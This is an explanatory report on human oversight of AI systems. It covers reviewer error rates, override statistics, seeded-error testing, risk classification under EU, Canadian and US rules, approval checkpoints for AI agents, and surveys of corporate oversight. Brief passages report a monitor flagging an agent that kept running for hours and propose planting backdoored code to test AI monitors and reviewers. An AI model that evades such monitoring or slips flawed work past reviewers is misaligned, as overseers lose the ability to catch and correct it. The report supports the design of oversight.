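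The employer could instead require both recruiters to agree before they change anything. If their mistakes are unrelated, this leaves about 339 errors at the 5% error rate, slightly more than one recruiter would leave. At the 1% error rate, it leaves about 69, compared with 145 for one recruiter, because two people rarely change the same correct decision to a wrong one. Requiring agreement therefore suits a system that is already very accurate. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal or other major effects, with a formal procedure for settling disagreements.

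The employer can measure the overlap by giving both recruiters the same 100 known errors. If each misses 40 and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about 16 of the same errors. If they both miss 35 of the same errors, the second recruiter adds very little.

Working with a colleague may also make each person less careful. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case with two designated overseers and identified a risk that each would feel less responsible because of the other. If each recruiter relied on the other and found only 40% of the errors, the pair would find 64% at best, hardly more than one careful recruiter would find alone.

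### What routine records can reveal

Most employers do not know their system's error rate or their reviewers' detection rate, but they do have records of how long each review took and how it ended. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking the average review time per case and how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case to someone more senior.

Review time and approvals per hour can reveal reviews too fast to be genuine, but a normal review time does not prove that anyone read the application. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight, which is a sensible way to prevent rushed reviews.

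The length of the review queue shows whether reviewers are keeping up. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that pace, staff would need almost two years to clear the backlog, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

They also propose measuring the whole delay from an AI system's action to the repair, including the time to raise an alert, the time until someone looks at it and the time to fix the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A measure that stopped when the review began would have left out most of the delay.

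#### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Reviewers may override few decisions because the system is good or because they are not paying attention. In the employer's example, the override rate can be the same in both cases. When the system is wrong 1% of the time, the careful recruiter makes 153 overrides a year, of which 54 correct an error and 99 reverse a correct decision. If the system is instead wrong 5% of the time, an inattentive recruiter who recognises only 13% of the errors and reverses 1% of the correct decisions also makes about 153 overrides. Both recruiters have an override rate of 1.5%, but the careful one leaves 145 wrong decisions and the inattentive one leaves 537.

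The employer can tell a careful recruiter from an inattentive one by having an independent expert re-examine a sample of the decisions each confirmed. In samples of 1,000, the expert should find about 5 errors for the careful recruiter and about 45 for the inattentive one. The EDPS recommends auditing a defined share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including different types of outcome. An audit of overrides alone would miss the errors that the recruiter let through.

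A low override or escalation rate may also reflect pressure from managers. In the Polish employment offices, some managers discouraged advisers from overruling the system. ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI, calls for a log of overrides with the reasons for each. The log helps to show whether those overrides were justified, but it doesn't capture cases where staff were afraid to override the system.

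A high override rate may mean that reviewers are alert, but it may also mean that they are too suspicious or, as the EDPS checklist warns, that the system is not yet fit for use.

#### Better judgement or more suspicion

Reviewers who start catching more errors may have become better at recognising them or just more willing to reject what they review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that oversee other AI systems, notes that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish the two. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of studies that measure only people's accuracy and how often they agree with the AI.

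Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from noise, separates them. Its measure of how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones is called sensitivity. In the version that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies to checking work:

sensitivity = *z*(share of errors corrected) − *z*(share of correct items changed)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 1% becomes about −2.33. The recruiter corrects 54% of the errors under review and changes 1% of the correct decisions, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.4. The engineer corrects 25% of the errors and changes 0.5% of the correct decisions, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.9.

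If the recruiter became more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct decisions, they might correct 63% of the errors, but they would also change about 1.8% of the correct decisions. With a system error rate of 5%, the total after review would rise from 325 errors to about 357. A manager who counted only the errors caught would think the review had improved.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

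A *seeded error* is a mistake that a tester deliberately places among the outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. The tester knows the right answer, so the test measures the detection rate directly. Pistillo and colleagues describe two US precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the testers but not to the laboratory. They propose that AI companies similarly plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

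The employer could invent a well-qualified applicant, mark the application as rejected and see whether the recruiter reverses the decision. It should not plant a mistake in a real person's file, because that person could miss out on the job if the recruiter didn't catch it. The EDPS recommends running such tests regularly where they neither affect individuals nor disrupt the reviewers' work, and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

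Tests of AI systems that review scientific papers can inform the design of similar tests for people. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports a test in which experimenters planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important text. Omissions matter in hiring too, because the software may ignore a qualification without stating anything false. But counting only the planted errors a reviewer catches does not measure how often the reviewer objects to something correct, so a recruiter who reversed every rejection would get full marks.

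*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses that problem by including a clean copy of each paper. The testers also plant errors of three grades, from subtle to blatant, and spread them thinly so that the papers resemble ordinary ones. An employer testing its recruiters should do the same, because a recruiter who meets ten obvious mistakes in one morning will realise they are being tested.

Small tests give imprecise results. A recruiter who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If the recruiter catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. Spread over a year, 200 seeded errors is fewer than one per working day. Perfect scores also need to be read with caution, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a standard correction that adds half a hit to the score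 and one to the number of errors, which makes ten out of ten count as about 95%.

Even a large test probably overstates how well reviewers detect errors. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work. Seeded errors may also differ from the system's real ones. An employer can reduce this problem by basing the seeded errors on mistakes the system has made, although that still leaves out the kinds of mistake nobody has noticed yet.

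### Checklists and empirical tests of compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests as ways to judge whether providers and deployers meet the AI Act's oversight duties. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that the reviewer has been trained and told about automation bias. An empirical test would measure whether reviewers who monitor the system for a set period detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that should be overridden.

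Checklists take little effort to use, and they work well for things that are either present or absent. A missing stop button, for example, is a serious defect that an auditor can find without an experiment. But a signed training form does not show that the recruiter can recognise a wrongful rejection, and the inattentive recruiter who recognises 13% of errors could pass every item on the auditor's list. Langer and colleagues add that a complete checklist may be impossible, since there is no obvious limit to the number or detail of its requirements.

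Empirical tests measure the outcome the law is meant to achieve, but they cost much more. They require people who know how to design and interpret such studies, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Small businesses would find these demands especially hard to meet. But Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could justify after the fact whatever they had done.

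They suggest combining a checklist with an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. This seems too lenient for high-risk systems, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer about whether the review works. A seeded-error test would be a better minimum, and it need not be a full scientific study.

The EDPS checklist already includes questions about whether the organisation has indicators such as an error detection rate and whether it introduces test anomalies. It sets no pass mark, so an organisation could answer yes to both while its reviewers missed most of the errors. The EDPS describes the list as a tool for self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance.

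Both methods are hard to apply to some legal duties because the right answer is uncertain. A tester who plants a misread date knows that the recruiter should correct it. It is often harder to decide whether a rejection was unfair because, as Langer and colleagues point out, there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy them all at once.

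## How reviewers are assigned by risk class

Careful reading and seeded-error tests take too long for any organisation to check every AI system equally. Most laws and company policies therefore sort systems into *risk classes* by the harm they could do. Higher classes require more review, so whoever assigns a system's class largely decides how much review it gets.

### The EU AI Act

A system can enter the AI Act's high-risk class in two ways. Either it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, or its intended purpose appears on a list of uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and policing. The provider classifies its own system, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and national authorities supervise the provider. The Commission published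 the draft for comment in May 2026, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

A system's risk class depends only on its intended purpose, so a company cannot lower it by promising human review. If adding a reviewer could take a system out of the high-risk class, the company would also escape the duty to give that reviewer training and authority.

A provider can still claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Software that sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database can qualify, but software that scores the CVs cannot. Systems that profile people, for example by predicting their performance at work, never qualify.

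The provider must write down its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can then examine the claim and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. But a provider that decides its tool is not on the list has no exemption to claim and does not have to register, so the authorities may never learn about the tool.

Splitting a system into parts does not let the provider avoid the high-risk classification. Suppose one AI agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third drafts a shortlist. The European Commission would treat all three as one high-risk system, even if the first would qualify for an exemption on its own.

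#### What the high-risk class requires

Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission consolidated text). A tool that rejects applicants by itself should therefore get stronger oversight than one that only suggests an order for reading them, though both are high-risk. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26(2), the deployer supplies the people who carry out the oversight. There is no set scale for deciding how many reviewers or minutes per case a given level of risk requires.

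Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, through the two-person rule in Article 14(5) described earlier. The rule covers systems that identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database, such as one that checks station camera footage against the faces of known suspects. It does not cover an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph, unless the gate also searches a criminal database.

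Requiring two people to confirm a match prevents some mistakes and causes others, as it does when two recruiters must agree. If each person confirms 10% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair confirms 1% of the false matches but rejects 19% of the true ones.

EU or national law can exempt authorities such as the police and border agencies from this rule, even though they can arrest or deport someone after a false match. The exemption may speed up their work, but it is hard to justify on the basis of risk.

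#### The timetable and the missing standards

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission explains that systems already on the market before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

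Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into working instructions. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards for the Act by 30 April 2025 (Salgado-Criado, *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The planned standard on oversight, EN 18229-1, was still under development in February 2026, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) by the German engineering association VDE. The standard will cover, among other things, the measures deployers take and the skills their designated reviewers need. An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, was also in development in 2025.

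Neither standard is likely to specify how much review is enough. Salgado-Criado expects that under generic standards, deployers will have to choose their own acceptable ranges, such as how far selection rates may differ between two groups of applicants.

### Canada's impact levels

Under Canada's rules, a federal department scores a system by answering a weighted questionnaire about its design, algorithm and data, and about the type and impact of the decision. The total gives an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). This level determines what expert review the whole system needs before launch. At the higher levels, a person also decides each case.

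| Impact level | Expert review before launch | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not required | The system |
| 2 | At least one expert | The system |
| 3 | At least one expert | A human |
| 4 | At least two experts and two independent reports | A human |

As in the EU, having a human reviewer does not exempt a system from the rules. The rules apply even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Safeguards do not lower a system's impact level either. Only a new assessment with updated information can change it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

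Canada is much more specific than the EU about who reviews the system before launch. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience, and the guide strongly recommends using several people to cover both technical and ethical questions. Someone who helped design the system has a potential conflict of interest, so the engineer who built the fictional employer's screening tool would be a poor choice. Two departments that review each other's work also have a potential conflict, since each has a reason to be lenient.

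The reviewer first checks the impact level. If the department's answers do not match the evidence, the review stops until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The finished report goes to a senior official before launch, and the department publishes it or a plain-language summary.

Peer review is a good check on self-classification, but level 1 projects do not need it, so a department that wrongly scores its system at level 1 also avoids the reviewer who would have caught the mistake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the results of every assessment. This gives outsiders a chance to object, though they would have to notice the error without seeing most of the evidence.

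### US agencies, South Korea and banks

US federal agencies also classify their own systems. Under the Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, AI is "high-impact", with or without human oversight, when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before use, assess its impact, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must also review it independently. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use, so the same agency classifies a system and can exempt it.

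Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a company first judges whether its system is "high-impact", a class that includes uses in health care, recruitment and loan screening. If it is unsure, it can ask the science ministry to confirm. If the system is high-impact, the company must have people manage and supervise it.

Banks were sorting statistical models by risk long before most companies used AI. They commonly assign each model to a tier based on its complexity and how much money depends on it, and validate the top tier most thoroughly. In 2011 guidance, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. Under this guidance, validators needed some independence from the model's developers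 and users. They also needed the right incentives, which the staff who processed Robodebt notices lacked.

#### Medicine factories

Under Annex 22, a draft EU rule for medicine manufacturers, the amount of human review depends on how critical the task is and how well the manufacturer tested the model, and someone may have to check every output. A manufacturer may test a model less if a person takes responsibility for the decisions it informs, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. But the manufacturer must then monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process.

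Under the draft, generative AI should not perform tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, however many people check it. In less critical work, qualified people may use it if they take responsibility for checking that its outputs are fit for purpose. The draft was not yet final in November 2026.

### How companies sort their own systems

Many AI uses fall outside these laws, and companies need their own way to rank them. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose scoring a system by how much it influences the decision and by the consequence of an error. Consequence includes how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether anyone could detect the error in time.

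| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium risk | Medium-high risk | High risk |
| **Medium influence** | Low-medium risk | Medium risk | Medium-high risk |
| **Low influence** | Low risk | Low-medium risk | Medium risk |

In their examples, a system that recommends whether to grant bank loans has high influence and high consequence, so a loan officer makes each final decision and can pause the system if it proves biased. A system that predicts which students will struggle has high influence but medium consequence, so teachers check its predictions before acting. Software that schedules hospital appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so it runs by itself while staff watch for problems.

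The borders between the classes are less clear than they appear in the grid. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign "medium" risk to a human in the loop in one sentence and include it in the range for a human on the loop in the next. A company would need to decide which form of oversight applies to medium risk before using the grid.

Influence is also hard to score because it depends on how people behave. A screening tool has high influence if the recruiter rarely reads past its score, even though the employer might rate that influence as low because the recruiter decides. The European Commission describes a similar case, in which a background-check tool labels some applicants "high risk". People formally review the files, but the label heavily influences who advances.

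#### Fast approval for low-risk uses

Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, an article from Boston Consulting Group, add two questions to the usual one about harm: has the company seen a similar use before, and does it already have safeguards for it? A short online form collects the answers and sends each proposed use down one of four routes:

- *Self-service*, for common uses with low risk. The team can start within hours without waiting for approval, but the company records the system in an inventory.
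- *Trust but verify*, for higher risks that the company already knows how to handle. A quick review, which takes days, concentrates on what has changed.
- *Strategic review*, for high or unfamiliar risks. Technical, legal, security and business experts examine the system together.
- *Prohibited*, for uses whose risks the company will not accept.

Mills and colleagues suggest that self-service could cover at least 75% of requests and strategic review 5% to 15%, but they give no data for these shares. They argue for speed partly on safety grounds. If a harmless tool takes months to approve, teams will start using tools without telling anyone, and the company cannot review systems it does not know about.

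All four routes concern permission to start. A company that stops there has reviewed the plan for a system but none of its outputs.

### Sorting an agent's actions

A single risk class is a poor fit for an AI agent, because the same agent may read a calendar and send a large payment within a minute. A company can instead class each action by how much harm it could do and whether it can be undone. An agent can usually search files without approval. It can make small, reversible changes if someone later checks a sample of them. It should wait for a person's approval before taking any action that could be harmful and would be hard to undo.

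The software that connects an agent's AI model to its tools can enforce this. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that this software can include checkpoints where the agent needs approval. Each request is likely to get more attention if fewer actions need approval. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can fail.

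Whether an action is reversible often depends on who else it involves. An employer can restore a deleted line in its own payroll records, but it needs a bank's help to recover a payment. Reid and colleagues describe a similar loss of control when an organisation's agents begin to deal with other organisations' agents, because no single organisation can then correct the whole system.

### Reviewers for three systems at one employer

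Suppose the fictional employer has 500 staff and uses three AI systems: one that summarises meetings, its job-screening tool and an agent that runs the payroll.

**The meeting summariser** drafts a summary and a follow-up email for the organiser to send. Mills and colleagues use almost the same example for their self-service route. The employer does not need a designated reviewer, because the organiser was at the meeting and can correct the draft in a minute or two. Someone in the IT department should keep the tool in the inventory and ask twice a year what people use it for.

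That question matters because an employer can put the same software to a different use. A manager who records job interviews and asks the tool which candidate gave the best answers is using it to evaluate applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. By changing the tool's purpose in this way, the employer may take on the legal duties of a provider. The European Commission would treat the tool as high-risk from the start if the supplier marketed it for all kinds of work without consistently excluding high-risk uses.

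The job-screening tool belongs in the top risk class because it strongly influences hiring decisions and a mistake can deprive someone of a job. The recruiter reads its decisions for two hours a day, before any letters go out. An analyst compares scores across groups of applicants every three months. Someone outside both recruitment and IT checks the tool's risk class and runs the seeded-error tests.

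Requiring a second recruiter to agree to every change would take little time, and it more than halved the wrong decisions in the earlier example with a 1% error rate. The first recruiter in that example wants to change about 160 decisions a year, and the second would need eight hours a year to read those applications at three minutes each. The employer should mix in some applications that the first recruiter left alone, so that the second does not know which ones the first wanted to change.

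**The payroll agent.** The employer classes this system action by action.

| Action | Can the employer undo it? | Possible harm | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read timesheets | Nothing to undo | Low | None, but the software logs the action |
| Draft payslips | Yes, until payday | Low | A payroll clerk checks a sample and every unusually large change |
| Change an employee's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | High for one person | A clerk telephones the employee first |
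| Send the monthly payments | Only with the bank's help | High for up to 500 people | The payroll manager approves the total and the exceptions |
| Lower someone's pay because of poor ratings | Partly | High | None, because the agent has no permission to do it |

The agent's legal class is less obvious than the screening tool's. The European Commission would exempt a system that only compiles attendance records into reports, but it classes a system that sets drivers' pay from their ratings and completion times as high-risk. An agent that multiplies recorded hours by an agreed wage falls between the two, probably closer to the attendance reports. A payment error could still leave 500 people unable to pay their rent, so the employer should require approval for the payments whatever the agent's legal class.

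Requiring human approval also changes the agent's risk class in the company's own scheme. Mills and colleagues would expect most organisations to prohibit a new agent that draws on outside data and can start transactions without human approval. If the manager has to approve each payment run, the employer could reasonably move its agent to strategic review. The same requirement would not change a high-risk system's classification under the AI Act.

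### The argument for proportionate review

The case for giving most review to the highest risk class rests on three premises, each partly right: reviewers' attention is scarce, an organisation can rank risks before anyone gets hurt, and review prevents the most harm where the risk is highest.

#### Attention is scarce

Hardly anyone disputes this premise. Mills and colleagues warn that low-risk requests take attention away from the high-risk ones that need it. Salgado-Criado gives the example of bank investigators who receive large numbers of alerts about possible money laundering. Automating the low-priority alerts leaves them more time for the serious cases.

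But systems in low risk classes also cause harm, partly because there are so many of them. Suppose a company has 300 AI systems in its lowest class and 20 in its highest. If each low-class system has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident each year and each high-class system has a 5% chance, the company should expect three incidents a year from the low class and one from the high class.

An hour of review probably still prevents more harm when spent on a use in the high-risk class, since each one is five times as likely to go wrong, so this does not justify equal review. But the lowest class does need something cheaper than a designated reviewer, such as automatic monitoring and an easy way for people to complain. Salgado-Criado goes further, arguing that every level of risk needs oversight because any system can have flaws or get worse over time, but would allow a machine to provide that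 oversight where it does the job better than a human.

#### An organisation can rank risks beforehand

Some systems are easy to rank without evidence from past incidents. A payroll agent, for example, can clearly do more damage than a meeting summariser. Classifying systems in the middle of the scale takes judgement, and the organisation making that judgement usually saves money by choosing the lower class. The AI Act, Canada's directive and the US memorandum all rely on this kind of self-assessment, at least at first.

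Outside checks help most if they include systems that their owners consider harmless. A company could ask someone independent to recheck the risk class of a random sample of its low-risk uses each year. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if the reviewer examined 20 of 300 such uses and found them all correctly classed, as many as 40 of the 300 could still plausibly be misclassed. Even so, this would be better than Canada's arrangement, in which the reviewer who checks a project's risk level never sees projects at level 1, the lowest.

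Rankings also go out of date, as happened with the meeting summariser. A company can require a new assessment whenever a system's function changes, as Canada does, but a change in how people use the same software is easier to miss.

#### Review prevents the most harm where risk is highest

This is the weakest premise as it stands, because a risk class mostly reflects how bad an error would be. The benefit of review also depends on how often errors occur and whether a person can recognise and correct them. The formula for errors after review extends to harm. If *H* is the harm from an uncorrected error and *K* is the harm from spoiling a correct output, then:

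harm prevented per output reviewed = *e·d·a·H* − (1 − *e*)·*f·K*

A high *H* makes review more valuable, but it cannot help if reviewers recognise none of the errors.

Another problem with the premise is that one system can produce both trivial and serious outputs. Suppose 1 in 100 requests to change an employee's bank details is fraudulent and would divert €2,000 of salary, and a six-minute phone call from a clerk stops 90% of these frauds. Ignoring the clerk's own mistakes, each call saves €18 on average, or €3 a minute. Now suppose 1 in 1,000 routine payslips is wrong by €20, and a clerk who spends a minute on each payslip catches half of these errors. That check saves an average of one cent a minute. If the same payroll agent handles both tasks, giving it a single level of review would either waste time on payslips or miss frauds.

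Outputs should be ranked by risk as well as systems. Some breast-screening programmes do this by using software to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. Annex 22 includes a similar approach, in which the model marks low-confidence cases as "undecided" and a person takes them over.

Software can also rank risks wrongly. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a medicine manufacturer whose AI tool rated the risk of production problems. Its quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. A later comparison across sites showed that one packaging site had never received a rating above medium, though some of its problems should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low scores to reports without words such as "sterile". If the manufacturer had sent only high-rated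 problems to its reviewers, they would have seen none from the packaging site.

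## What companies report about reviewers and incidents

Researchers study how companies oversee their AI systems by reading what the companies publish or by asking employees. But companies choose what to publish, and employees may not know who checks an AI system in another department.

### What companies publish

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. About 370 of them (12.4%) disclosed a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, and 15.4% said they could trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation. More companies, 40%, reported that a board or committee oversees AI. A board that approves AI projects is at most a human in command, so a company can have one even if nobody reviews its systems' outputs.

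The researchers had a language model read annual reports, privacy policies, web pages and similar documents and fill in a questionnaire for each company. They told it to record an answer only if a document explicitly stated it, and coded vague or incomplete statements as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

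Some companies may review their AI without saying so in these documents. A bank might require two people to approve every large loan and never mention this in its annual report. The other 87.6% of companies combines those that said nothing with those that said they had no oversight policy, so the true share with a policy is probably higher than 12.4%. The share with effective review could still be lower than 12.4%, because a policy may exist only on paper, like the Polish advisers' power to override their profiling system.

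Companies that disclose one safeguard tend to disclose others. Of the 836 companies that reported any AI impact assessment, 28.7%, or about 240, also disclosed a human-oversight policy, compared with about 130, or 6%, of the other 2,136 companies. Companies that assess an AI system's impact may discover that it needs a reviewer, or some companies may publish more about everything they do. Companies worth at least $50 billion were also more likely than those worth under $2 billion to report independent AI ethics resources (16.4% against 6%), and they have more staff both to oversee AI and to write about it.

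The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO selected companies within each sector mainly by market value and number of employees, so their results provide little evidence about an employer with 500 staff.

### What staff report

ISACA is a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern IT systems. ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 people in such jobs around the world how humans oversee AI-generated actions at their organisations:

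- 36% said that humans approve most actions beforehand
- 26% said that humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards
- 11% said that humans step in only when alerted to a possible problem
- 20% did not know

ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* reports that, of 681 people surveyed in Europe in February 2026, 40% said humans approve most AI actions beforehand and 26% said humans review decisions afterwards.

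These shares are much higher than the 12.4% of companies with a published policy, but both results can be right. People may approve an AI system's actions even if their company has no published policy requiring it. ISACA also counted individuals rather than companies, and several of them may work for the same company.

An organisation where humans approve "most" actions may be no safer than one where they review a selection, because the unapproved actions may be the most dangerous. An employer that requires approval only for actions that could do serious harm would have to choose a weaker-sounding answer.

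ISACA also asked how quickly the organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of the respondents, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take up to an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. A respondent who does not know may have a colleague who does, so the result does not mean that 56% of organisations lack a way to stop their systems. It is more worrying that 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

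#### JumpCloud's figures on AI agents

JumpCloud sells software that controls which people and AI agents can use a company's systems. For *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows*, it surveyed 800 IT leaders at American and British organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees. A quarter of the organisations required human review before an agent took a high-risk action, down from 40% six months earlier. Over the same period, the share that let agents act without human review rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the action.

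JumpCloud describes the trend as only "directional", because the questions, answer options and mix of respondents differed between the two surveys. For example, the later survey included only organisations that mainly use Google Workspace. If the fall was really this large, many companies had removed the human from the loop just as their agents took on more important work.

The starting figure of 11% is also doubtful. JumpCloud reported in an earlier announcement that 24% of organisations let agents take high-risk actions with no human supervision. If this and the later 26% measure the same thing, the share barely changed. The two figures may cover different groups of organisations, but then the 11% baseline needs an explanation.

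JumpCloud's July 2026 press release, *New Study* (2026), is headlined "Most Organizations Have Abandoned Human AI Oversight" and promotes the company's product for managing agents. By JumpCloud's own figures, 60% of organisations did not require human review before high-risk actions at the start of those six months, so most cannot have abandoned it during that time.

JumpCloud's earlier survey found that human approval was less common in important business deployments (29%) than in testing (48%). Both figures come from the same survey, so the change in wording between surveys does not affect this comparison. A risk-based policy should produce the opposite pattern. The volume of actions may explain the difference, since a team can approve every action of an agent on trial but not thousands of actions a day.

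### Governance roles and actual reviewers

Several surveys ask whether companies have put someone in charge of AI. The publisher Gradient Flow surveyed 351 people in early 2025 and found that 59% of their organisations had a role or office for AI governance. Among organisations with up to 500 employees, the share was 36%. Pacific AI sponsored the survey, which recruited some respondents through newsletters, including Pacific AI's own. Gradient Flow warns that a yes-or-no question does not show how well established or funded such an office is.

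BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) gives similar figures for people responsible for complying with AI rules. BSI, which publishes standards and sells training in them, reports that 63% of organisations more than ten years old have a dedicated person or team for this, compared with 41% of those less than five years old. It also says informal, decentralised oversight is more common while organisations are still piloting AI, but gives no figures for this.

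None of these surveys shows how many companies use designated reviewers and how many rely on informal technical review. A head of AI governance may write policies without ever seeing a system's output. With or without a governance office, the fictional employer could assign a trained recruiter to read every rejection or leave the checking to whichever engineer had time.

This may explain why BSI associates wider use of AI with more formal governance, while JumpCloud finds less human approval in important deployments. A company that expands its use of AI might appoint a chief AI officer and, at the same time, stop requiring human approval for individual actions.

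A better survey would cover one system at a time. For the system that could do the most harm, researchers could ask who checked its outputs last week, whether anyone had assigned them to check, how many outputs they read and how many they changed. These two counts should come from records, because managers may not know them.

### Does better governance go with fewer losses?

The accounting and consulting firm EY links AI governance to fewer problems, based on an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives (EY, 2025). The executives all had some responsibility for AI, came from 21 countries and worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. Almost all (99%) reported that their organisation had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses above $1 million.

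EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies with defined principles for responsible AI had experienced 30% fewer risks than those without. It also reports that companies that had lost more than $10 million had on average 4.5 of 10 correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less.

The link with principles is weak evidence about human review, because a company can write principles without assigning anyone to check outputs. EY also seems to have counted the kinds of problem each company had, not how often each occurred, so one biased decision would count as much as a thousand. The second most common problem, reported by 55% of respondents, was harm to the company's sustainability goals, which a person checking outputs could do little to prevent.

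The link with controls is more relevant, but it has several possible explanations besides the controls themselves.

Technology, media and telecommunications companies were more likely than companies in other sectors to have a committee overseeing their AI principles (74% against 61%). These companies may also be better at building and choosing AI systems, which would make their losses smaller with or without a committee.

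A loss may come before a company's low score and explain it. A company that has just lost $10 million has probably investigated why, and its executives may have learned how many controls were missing. A company that has not yet had a serious incident might have the same gaps and not know it.

The same executive reported both the controls and the losses, and someone who spent a year setting up controls has a reason to believe they worked. Many executives may also be poor judges of controls, since only 12% could match the right controls to all five AI risks in EY's test. Similarly, in JumpCloud's *The Dual Disconnect* (2026), 40% of 825 IT leaders called their organisations mature in AI, but only about 22% of the organisations reached the top tier of JumpCloud's readiness score.

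Company size probably does not explain this result. A company with $50 billion in revenue can lose $10 million more easily than one with $1 billion, and it can also afford more controls. Size alone would therefore tend to produce larger losses at companies with more controls, but EY found smaller ones. The link might be stronger among companies of equal size. Size is a better explanation for some of EY's other findings, such as the link between real-time monitoring and revenue growth, because larger companies may have more money for both monitoring and expansion.

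EY also has a commercial interest, since it sells services and software for managing AI risk. This may have affected which comparisons it published, though it does not make the numbers wrong. BSI, which has a similar interest, reports "little evidence" that any one governance model is best at preventing failures. BSI compared arrangements such as a chief AI officer and a governance council, so its finding does not contradict EY's claim that having more controls helps.

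#### Two surveys, 99% and 8%

In a different survey, only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. The AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey polled business leaders in several regions, excluding China, for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Much of the gap between 8% and 99% probably comes from what each survey counted. The AI Index used an OECD definition that requires harm such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. EY asked about financial loss from AI-related risks, which included failure to comply with AI regulations. EY also surveyed only very large companies. If a company paid consultants to bring a harmless chatbot into line with a new law, its executives might report a loss to EY but no incident to the AI Index.

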